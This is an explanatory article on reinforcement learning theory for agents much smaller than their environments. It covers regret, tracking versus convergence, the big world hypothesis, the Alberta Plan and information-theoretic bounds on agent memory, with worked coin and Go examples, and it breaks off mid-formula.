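# Agents Smaller Than Their Environments in Reinforcement Learning Theory

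## How reinforcement learning describes an agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to act so as to gain reward. The agent may be a program that plays Go, a controller for a robot arm or a system that forecasts electricity prices. The theory developed around problems in which a best way of behaving exists and a good learner finds it. Since about 2022, several research groups have instead studied problems in which the agent is far too small to represent the world it acts in and does better if it never stops learning. These groups keep most of the standard vocabulary but change a few of the assumptions behind it.

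### Actions, observations and rewards

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and the environment returns an observation $O_{t+1}$. The history $H_t = (A_0, O_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, O_t)$ is the record of these exchanges. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) defines an environment by a set of possible actions, a set of possible observations and a rule $\rho$ that gives the probability of each next observation from the history and the latest action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action from the history. These definitions allow observations that don't reveal the true state of the environment, and they allow the distant past to keep affecting later observations and actions.

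*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) treats the agent and its policy as the same thing, a function from histories to probabilities over actions. This definition applies whatever the agent consists of. A neural network together with its training algorithm is such a function, because the pair gives a distribution over next actions for any history.

Designers express what they want through the reward, a number $R_{t+1}$ that depends on the history, the action and the observation that follows. For a system that predicts tomorrow's electricity price, the prediction is the action, the observations might include weather and fuel costs, and the reward could be minus the squared error. To combine rewards over time, many designers discount later ones, but Kumar and colleagues use the long-run average reward per step because they have in mind agents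 that run indefinitely. As they point out, this has the odd effect that an agent that behaves badly for its first 10,000 steps and well ever after gets the same score as one that behaves well throughout.

One of their examples has two coins with unknown chances of landing heads. At each step the agent picks a coin to toss and sees the result. Suppose the reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the designer initially considers every bias equally likely, a coin that has shown $h$ heads in $n$ tosses has probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$ of landing heads next. The coin's bias never changes, but this probability does, because it reflects what the designer could know from the history.

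In reinforcement learning, anything the agent cannot change at will usually counts as part of its environment. The agent-environment boundary therefore need not follow the surface of a body. A robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment, as does the mechanism that computes its reward, even if they are all inside the robot.

### Full and partial views of the state

Most of the classical theory concerns a special kind of environment, the Markov decision process or MDP. Here the agent sees the state of the world directly, and the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write an MDP as a list of five items: the states, the actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$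 between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the expected return

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, one whose expected return is at least as high as any other's from every state. A table with one action for each state is enough for an optimal policy, which needs no memory because the current state already contains everything relevant to choosing an action.

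Few real agents see so much. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes the common situation: limited sensing prevents the agent from recovering the state from what it perceives. A robot in a building with two identical corridors cannot tell from its camera which one it is in. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, keeps the states and transitions of an MDP but hides the state, and adds a function $x(o|s)$ for the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. The agent has to infer where it is. In the ideal case it keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to every state, and after action $a$ and observation $o$ it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

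$$b'(s') \propto x(o|s') \sum_s p(s'|s,a)\, b(s)$$

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, and the factor in front reweights the result by how likely the new observation is in each state. The belief keeps all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so an agent can act on it as it would act on a visible state. But in a world with a million hidden states, the belief is a list of a million probabilities, and the agent also needs the correct $p$ and $x$ to update it. Practical agents instead keep a cruder summary of the history, called the agent state.

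Partial observation can also make an environment with fixed rules seem to change. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a changing problem in two ways. In one, the transition probabilities or rewards depend on time. In the other, the rules stay the same, and the problem seems to change because something the agent cannot see has shifted. Kumar and colleagues give a variant of their coin example that fits both descriptions. Before every toss, each coin has a fixed chance of being swapped for a new one with a new bias. The environment keeps changing for someone who tracks the odds of heads, but if the hidden state includes the current biases, the problem is an ordinary POMDP whose rules never change.

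### Regret, and the idea of finishing

In the standard picture, an agent eventually finishes learning. Abel and colleagues give the example of Go, where an agent that has mastered the game has completed its task and can stop learning. Theorists measure progress toward that point by regret, the reward an agent loses relative to a chosen benchmark policy.

Suppose an agent can toss either of two coins, which land heads 50 and 70 percent of the time. The benchmark is an agent that knows these odds and always tosses the second coin, averaging 0.7 heads per toss. The first agent doesn't know the odds, so it tosses each coin 100 times and then stays with whichever did better. If it picks the right coin, it loses about 20 heads in expectation, all during the trial. That is 0.02 per toss over 1,000 tosses and 0.0002 over 100,000. Theorists call this shrinking loss per toss vanishing regret. If the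 agent picks the wrong coin, it loses an average of 0.2 heads on every later toss, so well-designed algorithms keep testing the other coin at a diminishing rate.

When new coins keep replacing old ones, the agent has to use some tosses after each swap to learn about the new coin. Its regret per toss therefore never reaches zero when measured against a benchmark that is always given the current biases. Faster learning still increases total reward, and here it also raises the long-run average.

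Regret is defined only relative to a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark can decide the result. Kumar and colleagues show this with a stream of binary observations that share one fixed, unknown bias. Their agent makes the best prediction that the history allows. Its regret vanishes against a benchmark that is given the bias. Its regret is zero from the first step against a benchmark with no extra information, but that result is uninformative. Its regret never vanishes against a benchmark that is given all the future observations, although no agent could have done better. The first thing to check in a proof that a limited agent suffers regret forever is therefore what information the benchmark had.

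### Convergence and tracking

Convergence means that an agent settles on one fixed way of behaving, after which it no longer learns. Tracking means that it continually adjusts an approximate solution to fit current conditions, with no aim of reaching a final one. Often a single number in the learning algorithm separates the two. Many algorithms improve an estimate $U$ by moving it part of the way toward each new observation $Y$:

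$$U_{t+1} = U_t + \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - U_t)$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. If $\alpha$ is $1/n$ at the $n$th observation, $U$ is the plain average of all observations so far. Later observations move the estimate less, and for a coin whose bias never changes, the estimate converges to the true bias. If $\alpha$ is instead held constant at, say, 0.1, each new observation reduces the weight on every older one by a tenth. The estimate then follows recent observations and never settles.

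Suppose we toss a fair coin 1,000 times, then replace it with one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. Ten tosses after the swap, the plain average is about 0.504 in expectation, and the constant-step estimate is about 0.76. A hundred tosses after the swap, the plain average has risen only to 0.54, while the constant-step estimate is nearly 0.9. The constant-step estimate adapts faster but also fluctuates more. Before the swap, it typically missed the true value by about 0.11, while the plain average missed by less than 0.02.

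A bound in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) covers a general version of this trade-off. A learner with constant step size $\alpha$ follows a moving target through noisy observations for $T$ steps. If it starts exactly on the target, its cumulative tracking error is at most

$$\frac{\tau\sigma^2 T}{\kappa}\,\alpha + \frac{W_T}{\kappa^2}\,\alpha^{-2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise, $W_T$ measures how much the target moves over the whole run, and $\kappa$ and $\tau$ are constants of the problem. The first term is the cost of noise and grows with the step size. The second is the cost of lagging behind and shrinks with it. The sum is smallest when $\alpha^3 = 2W_T/(\kappa\tau\sigma^2T)$, as long as that gives a step size no greater than one. If the target keeps moving at a steady rate, $W_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the best step size stays at the same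 value above zero however long the run. If the target stands still, $W_T$ is zero and the bound keeps improving as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, which is the recipe for convergence. The formula gives the best step size for the bound, which may differ from the best one for the actual error, and a learner seldom knows $W_T$ beforehand.

Kumar and colleagues analyse a learner that predicts a randomly drifting quantity from noisy observations. With a well-chosen constant step size $\alpha$, the rule above predicts as well in the long run as any method that uses the whole history. The best $\alpha$ is smaller when the drift is slower.

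In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver argued that tracking can help even in worlds that do not change. They showed that a tracking learner can do better than any converging one on the Black and White problem, a small constructed task whose rules stay the same throughout. They found the same on a larger problem, a Go program that used temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the one that comes after it. According to Kumar and colleagues, a small agent gains by fitting itself to what will be useful soon when the world is much more complex than the agent and nearby moments resemble each other. One constructed task and one game cannot show how common such problems are.

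### Measuring information with a coin

Several of the newer theories measure an agent's limits in units of information, and they need two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random variable $B$ it is

$$\mathbb{H}(B) = -\sum_b \mathbb{P}(B=b)\,\log \mathbb{P}(B=b)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Kumar and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Entropy is also roughly the length of the shortest code that records the outcome without loss. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has only 0.47 bits because the result is easier to predict.

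Mutual information, $\mathbb{I}(B;C) = \mathbb{H}(B) - \mathbb{H}(B|C)$, is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. For example, suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly without showing which it is. An observer who has seen no tosses has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one, because heads and tails are equally likely. An observer who knows which coin it is has only 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the coin's identity and the next toss is 0.53 bits.

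An agent that remembers only the most recent toss stores one bit. Two tosses in a row agree 82 percent of the time, so the last toss gives only 0.32 bits of information about the next one. A longer memory would bring the useful amount closer to 0.53 bits but never past it, because old tosses help predict the next one only through what they reveal about the coin. A theory of small agents therefore has to track both how much an agent stores and how much of that helps it predict.

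### Two assumptions, and who questions them

The standard account assumes that the agent is outside its environment. In the definitions of Abel and colleagues, the agent and the environment are separate functions, and only actions and observations pass between them. Nothing in the environment can damage the agent's workings or penalize it for time spent computing, and the world that the agent has to predict does not contain the agent. This simplification is harmless for a Go program but less so for a robot whose processor can overheat. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant challenged the assumption in their work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on.

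The theory also assumes that the agent could in principle be large enough to represent the optimal policy, which defines the goal. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, so a table with one byte for each would take up a hundred million terabytes. Practitioners have always used approximations such as neural networks, but in the standard account these are imperfect attempts at the optimal policy, which remains the target. Abel and colleagues define the problem in a way that allows another reading. A designer looks for the agent that does best in an environment $e$ among a set $\Lambda$ of available agents. If $\Lambda$ contains only small agents, the best of them may behave quite differently from a smaller approximation of the optimal policy.

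Three groups have done most of the work on this second assumption. One formed around Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta, which has close ties to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Sutton, Koop and Silver all gave Alberta as their affiliation in 2007. Another is Benjamin Van Roy's group at Stanford, where Kumar and colleagues wrote their monograph. The third is at Google DeepMind, where Abel and five colleagues wrote the definition paper.

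The research groups overlap. Van Roy is an author of both of the main 2023 papers, listed under Stanford on one and Google DeepMind on the other. Kumar and colleagues present their problem as a special case of the one Abel and colleagues formulated, and they credit that paper with inspiring their contrast between vanishing regret and continual learning. Doina Precup, who worked on the definition with Abel, is also an author of the survey by Khetarpal and colleagues. Agreement between the two 2023 papers therefore carries less weight than agreement between independent groups would.

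## The big world hypothesis

The Alberta group's central claim is that learning agents are small compared with the worlds they act in, and that better computers won't change this. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set it out in a 2024 paper for the Finding the Frame workshop at the Reinforcement Learning Conference. Their big world hypothesis is that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent.

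Javed, a doctoral student at Alberta, had given a stronger version of the hypothesis in a March 2023 talk. According to the summary in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), he added that even with unlimited data, the agent cannot represent the optimal policy or the optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return from each state. More experience would not let such an agent finish learning, because it has no room to store everything there is to learn.

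An agent can be much smaller than its environment and still be able to represent the optimal policy. A thermostat is far simpler than the building it heats, but if the only goal is to keep one room near 20 degrees, a rule with a single threshold may be close to optimal. The size an agent needs depends on how much of the environment's complexity affects the reward. The hypothesis is about "many" problems, and which ones is an open question.

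### Will computers catch up?

Javed and Sutton argue that the big world hypothesis will hold even as computing power grows, because the world grows more complex too. Some researchers think agents can be large enough, and better computers might make problems that are too big for today's agents easy for later ones.

The big world hypothesis is most plausible where the world contains other agents. For example, a program that trades against ten rivals of its own size cannot hold a full model of all ten. If everyone's memory doubles, it still cannot, because each rival is also twice as complicated.

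The argument is weaker for closed problems. Go on a 5×5 board has the same number of positions however fast computers become. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a master's thesis at Alberta, cites work from 2003 showing that Black wins this game with perfect play. Larger boards are much harder, but their number of positions is also fixed.

Even a growing world must grow fast enough to keep limiting the agent. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020), an economics paper, studies a decision maker with $M$ memory states in a world with $N$ possible states, where $N$ grows in proportion to $M^h$. If $h$ is below 1, memory grows faster than the world, and the decision maker's performance approaches that of an ideal Bayesian learner. If $h$ is 1 or more, memory per world state does not grow and, under a further assumption, performance eventually gets worse even as memory increases.

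We can restate this condition in bits. A memory of $m$ bits has $2^m$ states and a world that takes $n$ bits to describe has $2^n$, so $h$ is roughly $n/m$. Suppose the world starts out a million times larger than the agent in bits, and every two years the agent's memory doubles while the world's description grows by half. The agent then needs about 48 doublings, or 96 years, to catch up. The hypothesis can therefore hold for decades even if the world grows more slowly than computers do. Javed and Sutton need the stronger premise, that the world keeps pace with computers, only if agents are to stay small forever.

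### Tracking in a world that never changes

The idea predates its name and underlies the 2007 experiments by Sutton and colleagues on the Black and White problem and Go. Anna Koop, one of the three authors, describes the experiments at length in her thesis, where she calls the Black and White problem the Half-Moon World.

This world has twenty squares, ten black ones in a row and ten white ones in a row. At each step the agent either wanders, which moves it at random to a neighbouring square, or looks, which shows it the colour of the square it is on. Its task is to predict what it will see when it looks. It doesn't know which square it is on, and its only adjustable memory is a single number $w$, from which it computes a probability of seeing black:

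$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

After each look it updates $w$, with $s = 1$ if it saw black and $s = 0$ if it saw white:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - y)$$

Koop scored the predictions by cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour it then saw. Half of all looks show black in the long run, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 per look. A converging agent with one number can't do better, however much data it gets.

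A tracking agent keeps $\alpha$ large. Suppose $\alpha$ is 4 and $w$ starts at 0. After the agent sees black once, $w$ is 2 and the predicted probability of black is 0.88. A second black raises it to 0.92, and a white after that lowers it to 0.23. These quick changes help because the agent moves at most one square at a time, so it is probably still in the region it saw last. Koop calls this property of experience temporal coherence.

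For each setting, she ran 30 episodes of 200,000 steps and measured the loss over the second half. The best tracker had a loss of 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 percent of steps, 0.24 at 50 percent, and 0.45 at 20 percent. A loss of 0.10 is equivalent to giving the right colour a probability of about 0.90 each time. The best step size was 8 when the agent looked on 80 percent of steps and 4 in the other two settings. Trackers with much larger step sizes did worse than the converged agent because they gave one colour such a high probability that they took many looks to recover after crossing into the other region.

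Nothing in this world changes except the agent's position, and the agent needs to track only because it can't see that position. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) makes the same point about the 2007 result. If the agent could see which square it was on, it could store twenty colours in a table, predict perfectly and stop learning.

A sceptic might say that the tracker is remembering rather than learning. Its update rule never changes, so under Abel and colleagues' definition the tracker is one fixed function from histories to predictions, and $w$ is a crude record of recent observations. The experiment shows that an agent does worse if it freezes its only memory than if it keeps using it, but a fixed program with some short-term memory could do as well as the tracker.

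### Tracking in Go

Go is a test of the idea without hidden information, since both players see the whole board. The larger boards have far too many positions to store separately, so David Silver's program RLGO evaluated each position by its small patterns of stones. It gave each pattern a weight, added up the weights of those on the board and converted the sum into an estimated probability of winning.

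Koop describes a contest between two versions of RLGO on a 5×5 board. Before each contest game, the converging version learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking version began each contest game with small random weights. Before every move, it learned from 10,000 games against itself, starting from the current position. Most 5×5 games are decided within 25 moves, so the tracking version usually had less training in total.

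One of Koop's examples shows why this could help. A stone in the centre of the board is usually valuable, so the converging agent gives it a high weight. In the example position, Black loses by playing in the centre and wins by playing in a corner, which is usually a poor move. The tracker chooses the corner because it only has to fit games that start from that position.

The versions played 200 games with each set of patterns, and the tracker won most of them:

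| Largest pattern | Number of features | Tracker's wins as Black | Tracker's wins as White | Tracker's wins overall | Tracker's training time per game | Converging agent's training time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 75 | 82% | 43% | 62.5% | 3.5 min | 10.1 min |
| 2×2 | 1,371 | 90% | 71% | 80.5% | 5.7 min | 13.8 min |
| 3×3 | 178,518 | 93% | 80% | 86.5% | 9.1 min | 22.2 min |

The tracker's lead grew as both agents got larger, but it should have shrunk if tracking only made up for small size. Koop suggests that with 75 features even the tracker may have been unable to distinguish enough positions to find the best moves. The tracker also simulated thousands of games during play while the converging agent simulated none, so some of the tracker's lead may have come from looking ahead rather than from continued learning.

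Silver later tested a version of RLGO with two sets of weights against the open-source program GnuGo at its weakest level. RLGO learned the long-term weights from 100,000 games of self-play and the short-term weights during play, from 1,000 simulated games per move. It won 5 percent of 200 games with only the long-term weights, 18 percent with only the short-term weights, and 32 percent with both, so lasting knowledge and quick adaptation each improved its play.

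The 2007 paper also covered agents that learn their own step size. Sutton's IDBD algorithm, from 1992, adjusts $\alpha$ in whichever direction would have reduced recent errors. In the Half-Moon World, with the agent looking on half of the steps, Koop started $\alpha$ at values between 0.1 and 10. It always settled between 4.7 and 4.9, inside the range she had found best by trial and error. Sutton and colleagues reported that learning the step size had a dramatic long-term effect on this problem but only a small one on a comparable problem where the agent converges. A tracking agent keeps benefiting from a good step size for as long as it runs, even after a converging agent would no longer need one.

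### The Alberta Plan

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022), in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, set out a research programme for the next five to ten years around long-lived agents in "a vastly more complex world". One of its main principles is temporal uniformity, meaning that the agent's algorithms treat all moments alike. There is no separate training phase, and if the agent learns or plans at all, it does so at every step. Sutton et al. also give low priority to special training sets and human assistance because, they argue, these don't scale with computing power. They acknowledge that all this goes against current practice.

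The plan treats limited computation as part of the problem. Sutton and colleagues want short time steps of equal length, which may end before the agent has found the best action, so acting quickly is sometimes better than acting well. An agent can also delay committing itself while it plans in the background, as a chess player might put off a committal move.

They also argue that as computing power becomes more plentiful, it increasingly determines how well agents perform. The world need not grow for this to be true, but extra computation must keep helping, which it would not do for an agent that already had the optimal policy. Kumar and colleagues, who limit their agent to a finite number of bits, assume outright that more capacity always raises average reward.

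The first of the plan's twelve steps continues the work on step sizes. A simple learner with fixed input features predicts a target whose relationship to those features slowly drifts. The goal is an algorithm that sets a separate step size for each feature, so that the learner adapts quickly where a feature is relevant and hardly at all where it isn't. Because the target drifts, success would show that the learner can follow change, but not that an agent can be better off tracking when the rules stay the same, as the Half-Moon World showed.

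Limited size becomes the main issue in Step 2, where the learner builds new features by combining old ones but can keep and evaluate only a limited number. It therefore has to decide which features to discard, and when, to make room for better ones. Later steps extend these methods to prediction over time, control and planning. In Step 11, an architecture called Oak does the same for a complete agent. It continually assesses the agent's features, the subtasks based on them, the behaviours learned for those subtasks and the models of what those behaviours lead to, and replaces the less useful ones. Step 12 uses such agents to improve the decisions of another agent, which could be a person.

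Researchers from outside Alberta have since joined the programme. Levandowski, D'Eramo and colleagues (2026), in *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, invited papers for a meeting in Montreal in August 2026, with Javed among the organisers. They define a big world as an environment more complex than the agent, omitting the phrase "orders of magnitude" from the 2024 definition.

### A claim, some advice and a bet

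The big world hypothesis is an empirical claim about the relative size of agents and their worlds. In his 2023 talk, Javed used it to argue that algorithms that work well in agents with more parameters than they need can fail in big worlds. He also presented a protocol for testing algorithms under big-world conditions, and concluded that the promising methods use little computation and learn continually.

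A test in which the agent is large enough to solve the task therefore reveals little about how a method will work when the agent is too small. As a remedy, Levandowski and colleagues suggest letting the environment use more computing resources than the agent. Koop had a related complaint about the standard practice of training a system, freezing it and then scoring it, which doesn't show what the system would have gained by adapting during the test.

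Continual learning helps a small agent when its experience has temporal coherence, but small size alone doesn't justify it. If the colours in the Half-Moon World were random on every look, the agent would be just as small, but the best prediction would always be 0.5, and a tracker would do worse by fitting noise. An agent that isn't small may also need to keep learning. One reason, given in *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the correct estimates of future reward depend on the agent's policy, so they change as the policy improves, even in a fixed environment.

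The Alberta Plan also bets that research on simple agents, learning from their own experience with limited resources, will produce the methods that matter when computers are much more powerful. Someone could accept the hypothesis and the advice and still favor large systems that learn most of what they know from prepared data and adapt a little during use. Silver's results give that view some support because his best Go player combined weights from offline training with weights learned during the game. Temporal uniformity rules out a separate training phase of that kind, although Sutton and colleagues accept that departing from it may sometimes be preferable.

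## Measuring what a limited agent knows

The Alberta researchers describe agents as small compared with their worlds, but they give no unit for an agent's size. Kumar and colleagues at Stanford measure an agent by how much information about the past its memory holds. For prediction problems, this lets them calculate how much reward the agent loses because of what its memory lacks.

### One standard for continual learners

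Researchers had been grading continual learners on separate behaviours, such as accuracy on old tasks, speed of relearning or use of memory, and had no way to say how much each should count. Kumar and colleagues replace these grades with one objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \bar r_\pi \quad \text{subject to a limit on computation per time step}$$

$$\bar r_\pi = \liminf_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T]}{T}$$

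This is the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$. The lim inf defines it even when the running average never settles, and gives the lowest level the average keeps returning to. Behaviours now matter only through their effect on reward, so forgetting a task that never comes back does not lower an agent's average.

The limit on computation affects which methods are best. With unlimited computing, a system that forecasts electricity prices could retrain its neural network on all past data after every new price. With a weekly limit on arithmetic operations, a large network can't process all that data even once a day. A common compromise is to retrain from scratch each month on the last twelve months of data. Kumar and colleagues consider this wasteful because it discards the computation that went into earlier networks.

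*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* deliberately leaves the limit on computation vague, because the scarce resource could be memory, arithmetic or communication between processors, depending on the technology. Most of its analysis assumes a single processor that performs a fixed number of operations per step. The paper offers its objective, maximizing average reward under the limit, as a way to compare agent designs, not as a problem anyone is expected to solve exactly, even in simple environments.

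### What the agent carries forward

An agent on a fixed budget can't reread its whole history at every step, because the history keeps growing. It has to keep a summary, the agent state $U_t$, and use it both to act and to compute the next summary:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,U_t), \qquad U_{t+1} \sim \psi(\cdot\,|\,U_t, A_t, O_{t+1})$$

Anything from the past that the agent will use later must be in $U_t$. In the Half-Moon World, the tracker's state was the single number $w$. The state of a neural network that learns as it goes consists of its weights, its current input and any stored examples. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to operate phone apps. They use "agent state" to mean the text in the model's context window, which a program produces by shortening or summarising the history. The Stanford definition would also include the weights,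 because training changes them.

Kumar and colleagues measure the information in the agent's state by its entropy, $\mathbb{H}(U_t)$, and call an upper limit on this entropy the agent's information capacity. They chose entropy because it approximates the number of nats needed to store the state without loss. It is only an approximation because entropy averages over all the states the agent might reach, while a computer needs room for the state the agent actually reaches.

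They argue that the difference between the entropy of an agent's state and the memory needed to store it is small for large agents. If the state could be written out in English, a code could store any such text in at most one bit more than $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the text's probability. Under suitable technical conditions, the encoded length per character approaches a constant as texts get longer, so two long texts with the same number of characters take up almost the same space. They think it plausible that this happens well before a trillion characters, and that the state of an agent on the scale of a large language model might run to five trillion. The argument doesn't cover agents with only a few possible states, whose entropy can be well below the memory they need.

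An agent with a fixed limit on entropy cannot keep even an exact average indefinitely. Suppose it counts the heads from a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $n$ tosses, every count from 0 to $n$ is equally likely, so the count has an entropy of $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, or about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses and 20 after a million. Once the entropy exceeds the agent's limit, the agent has to round.

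Anything that stays the same whatever happens adds no entropy. A clock needs more and more digits, but its reading at step $t$ is certain, so its entropy is zero. The frozen weights of a network trained beforehand don't count either, as long as the designer knows them. Their knowledge belongs to the rules $\psi$ and $\pi$, which the capacity version of the objective leaves free:

$$\max_{\psi,\pi}\ \bar r_{\psi,\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{H}(U_t) \le C \ \text{ at every step } t$$

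A capacity limit therefore restricts what an agent can learn from experience, while only the limit on computation restricts what its designer can build in.

### From missing information to lost reward

The main theorems concern prediction. At each step the agent gives a probability to every possible next outcome $Y_{t+1}$. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Let $P_t$ be the agent's prediction, $\tilde P_t$ the best prediction anyone could make from the agent state, and $P^*_t$ the best prediction anyone could make from the whole history. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

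$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

is the expected reward that a forecaster loses by announcing $Q$ when the right probabilities are $P$. The agent's expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(P^*_t\,\|\,P_t) = \mathbb{E}\,D(P^*_t\,\|\,\tilde P_t) + \mathbb{E}\,D(\tilde P_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

The left side is the agent's prediction error. The first term on the right is the informational error, which equals $\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; H_t \,|\, U_t)$, the information about the next outcome that is in the history but missing from the state. The last term is the inferential error, which comes from poor use of what the state contains.

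The best forecaster with the whole history has an expected loss of $\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1}|H_t)$, and the best forecaster with only the state has an expected loss of $\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1}|U_t)$. Informational error is the second loss minus the first. The state adds no information about the next outcome once the history is known, so $\mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1}|H_t) = \mathbb{H}(Y_{t+1}|U_t, H_t)$. Informational error is therefore the conditional mutual information $\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1}; H_t|U_t)$.

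A last theorem compares the agent with a forecaster who has no data, whose prediction is $P^*_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D(P^*_t\,\|\,P^*_0) - \mathbb{E}\,D(P^*_t\,\|\,\tilde P_t) = \mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1};U_t) \le \mathbb{H}(U_t)$$

The agent's informational error is lower than the error of a forecaster with no data by $\mathbb{I}(Y_{t+1};U_t)$, the useful information in the agent's state. An agent's memory can therefore reduce its error by at most the entropy of its state.

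We can work this out for the earlier example of an unseen coin that lands heads either 90 or 10 percent of the time. One of the memories below is a counter with four levels. It moves up one level after heads and down one after tails, and stays put if there is no further level in that direction. All figures are in bits.

| What the agent remembers | Entropy of the state | Useful information | Informational error |
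|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The last toss | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| The last two tosses | 1.68 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The four-level counter | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Every toss | Grows without limit | 0.53 | 0 |

The counter holds less information than the last two tosses but predicts better, because it accumulates evidence about which coin is being tossed. A good state doesn't help if the agent misreads it. For example, an agent that remembers one toss might give heads a probability of 0.9 after seeing heads. The correct probability is 0.82, since the toss could have come from the other coin, and the mistake adds 0.04 bits of inferential error.

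The inequality is much weaker than the equations. The next toss has only one bit of entropy, so no memory could reduce the error by more than one bit, and the inequality rules nothing out for a state with more entropy than that. The same is true for an agent that has to answer a million different yes-or-no questions, one per step. The agent needs information about all of them, but the inequality includes only the information that helps with the next answer.

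A small agent can also do better by ignoring something that a larger agent would learn. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, each bit in a stream differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability $p$, and the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. With unlimited memory, it would learn $p$, and its regret against a benchmark that knows $p$ would vanish. With one bit of memory, it can't store both the last bit and an estimate of $p$, so it stores the last bit and predicts a change only if the prior mean of $p$ is above one half.

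Suppose $p$ is 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2. An agent that never predicts a change is right 74 percent of the time on average, compared with 90 percent for the benchmark, so its average regret stays at 0.16 per step however long it runs.

Kumar and colleagues call this agent optimal, but an agent that updates at random can do slightly better. If it copies each new bit only 70 percent of the time and otherwise keeps its old one, it is right about 75 percent of the time. Keeping the old bit helps when the stream alternates, because the bit before last is then usually the right prediction. Regret still can't vanish, since being right 90 percent of the time requires both the last bit and the value of $p$.

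### Does limited computation mean limited memory?

The objective limits computation and the theorems are about information, but for a single neural network the two are closely connected. Predicting and training use every weight, so the computation per step is proportional to the number of weights, $N$. If each weight holds $K$ nats, the state can hold at most $NK$ nats. Networks usually retain far less than this from their data because much of their size is there to make training easier, which is one reason capacity is hard to measure.

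A designer can add memory with less extra computation by using a mixture of experts, a collection of networks of which only one runs at each step. The component that picks the network still has to score all of them, so computation grows with memory, but more slowly.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that external memory breaks the connection between the entropy of an agent's state and its computation per step in principle. If an agent wrote every observation to a disk and read a few records at random before it acted, the entropy of its state would grow forever while its computation per step stayed the same. They reply that stored records help only if the agent can find the relevant ones, and that searching a larger store takes more computation.

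How strong this reply is depends on the kind of search. If the agent knows exactly which entry it wants, a sorted index takes about 20 comparisons to find it among a million and about 40 among a trillion, so a million times more memory only doubles the work. If the agent has to judge which entries are relevant, the search may take much more computation.

They also argue more generally that a machine that can perform only so many operations per step has finite effective capacity, because it can carry out only a finite number of functions from observations to actions. This limits what an agent can use at once, but not what it can store for later. By the same inequality as before, an agent that reads at most 1,000 bits of its memory before each prediction can reduce its error by at most 1,000 bits. But it can read a different 1,000 bits each time, so over many steps it can use far more information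 than it could hold in a network of that size.

### Learning time and the size of the world

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) asked whether a small agent in a huge environment can learn in a reasonable time. Earlier guarantees depended on the number of states in the environment, which is effectively infinite in a complex one.

Their agent sorts every history into one of a fixed number of situations, which they call aleatoric states, using a fixed rule that updates the current situation after each observation. For each situation and action, it keeps a prediction of future reward and a count of how often it has tried that action. It takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns by a form of Q-learning, which moves each prediction toward the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next situation. The agent also raises its predictions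 for actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps trying them.

Treating different histories as the same situation has a cost, which Dong and colleagues call distortion, $\Delta$. It is the largest gap in achievable future reward, for the same action, between two histories that the agent can't tell apart. If distortion is zero, the agent's total regret after $T$ steps is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

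$$\left(\sqrt{SA} + \tau\right)T^{4/5} + SA\,T^{1/5} + \tau^5$$

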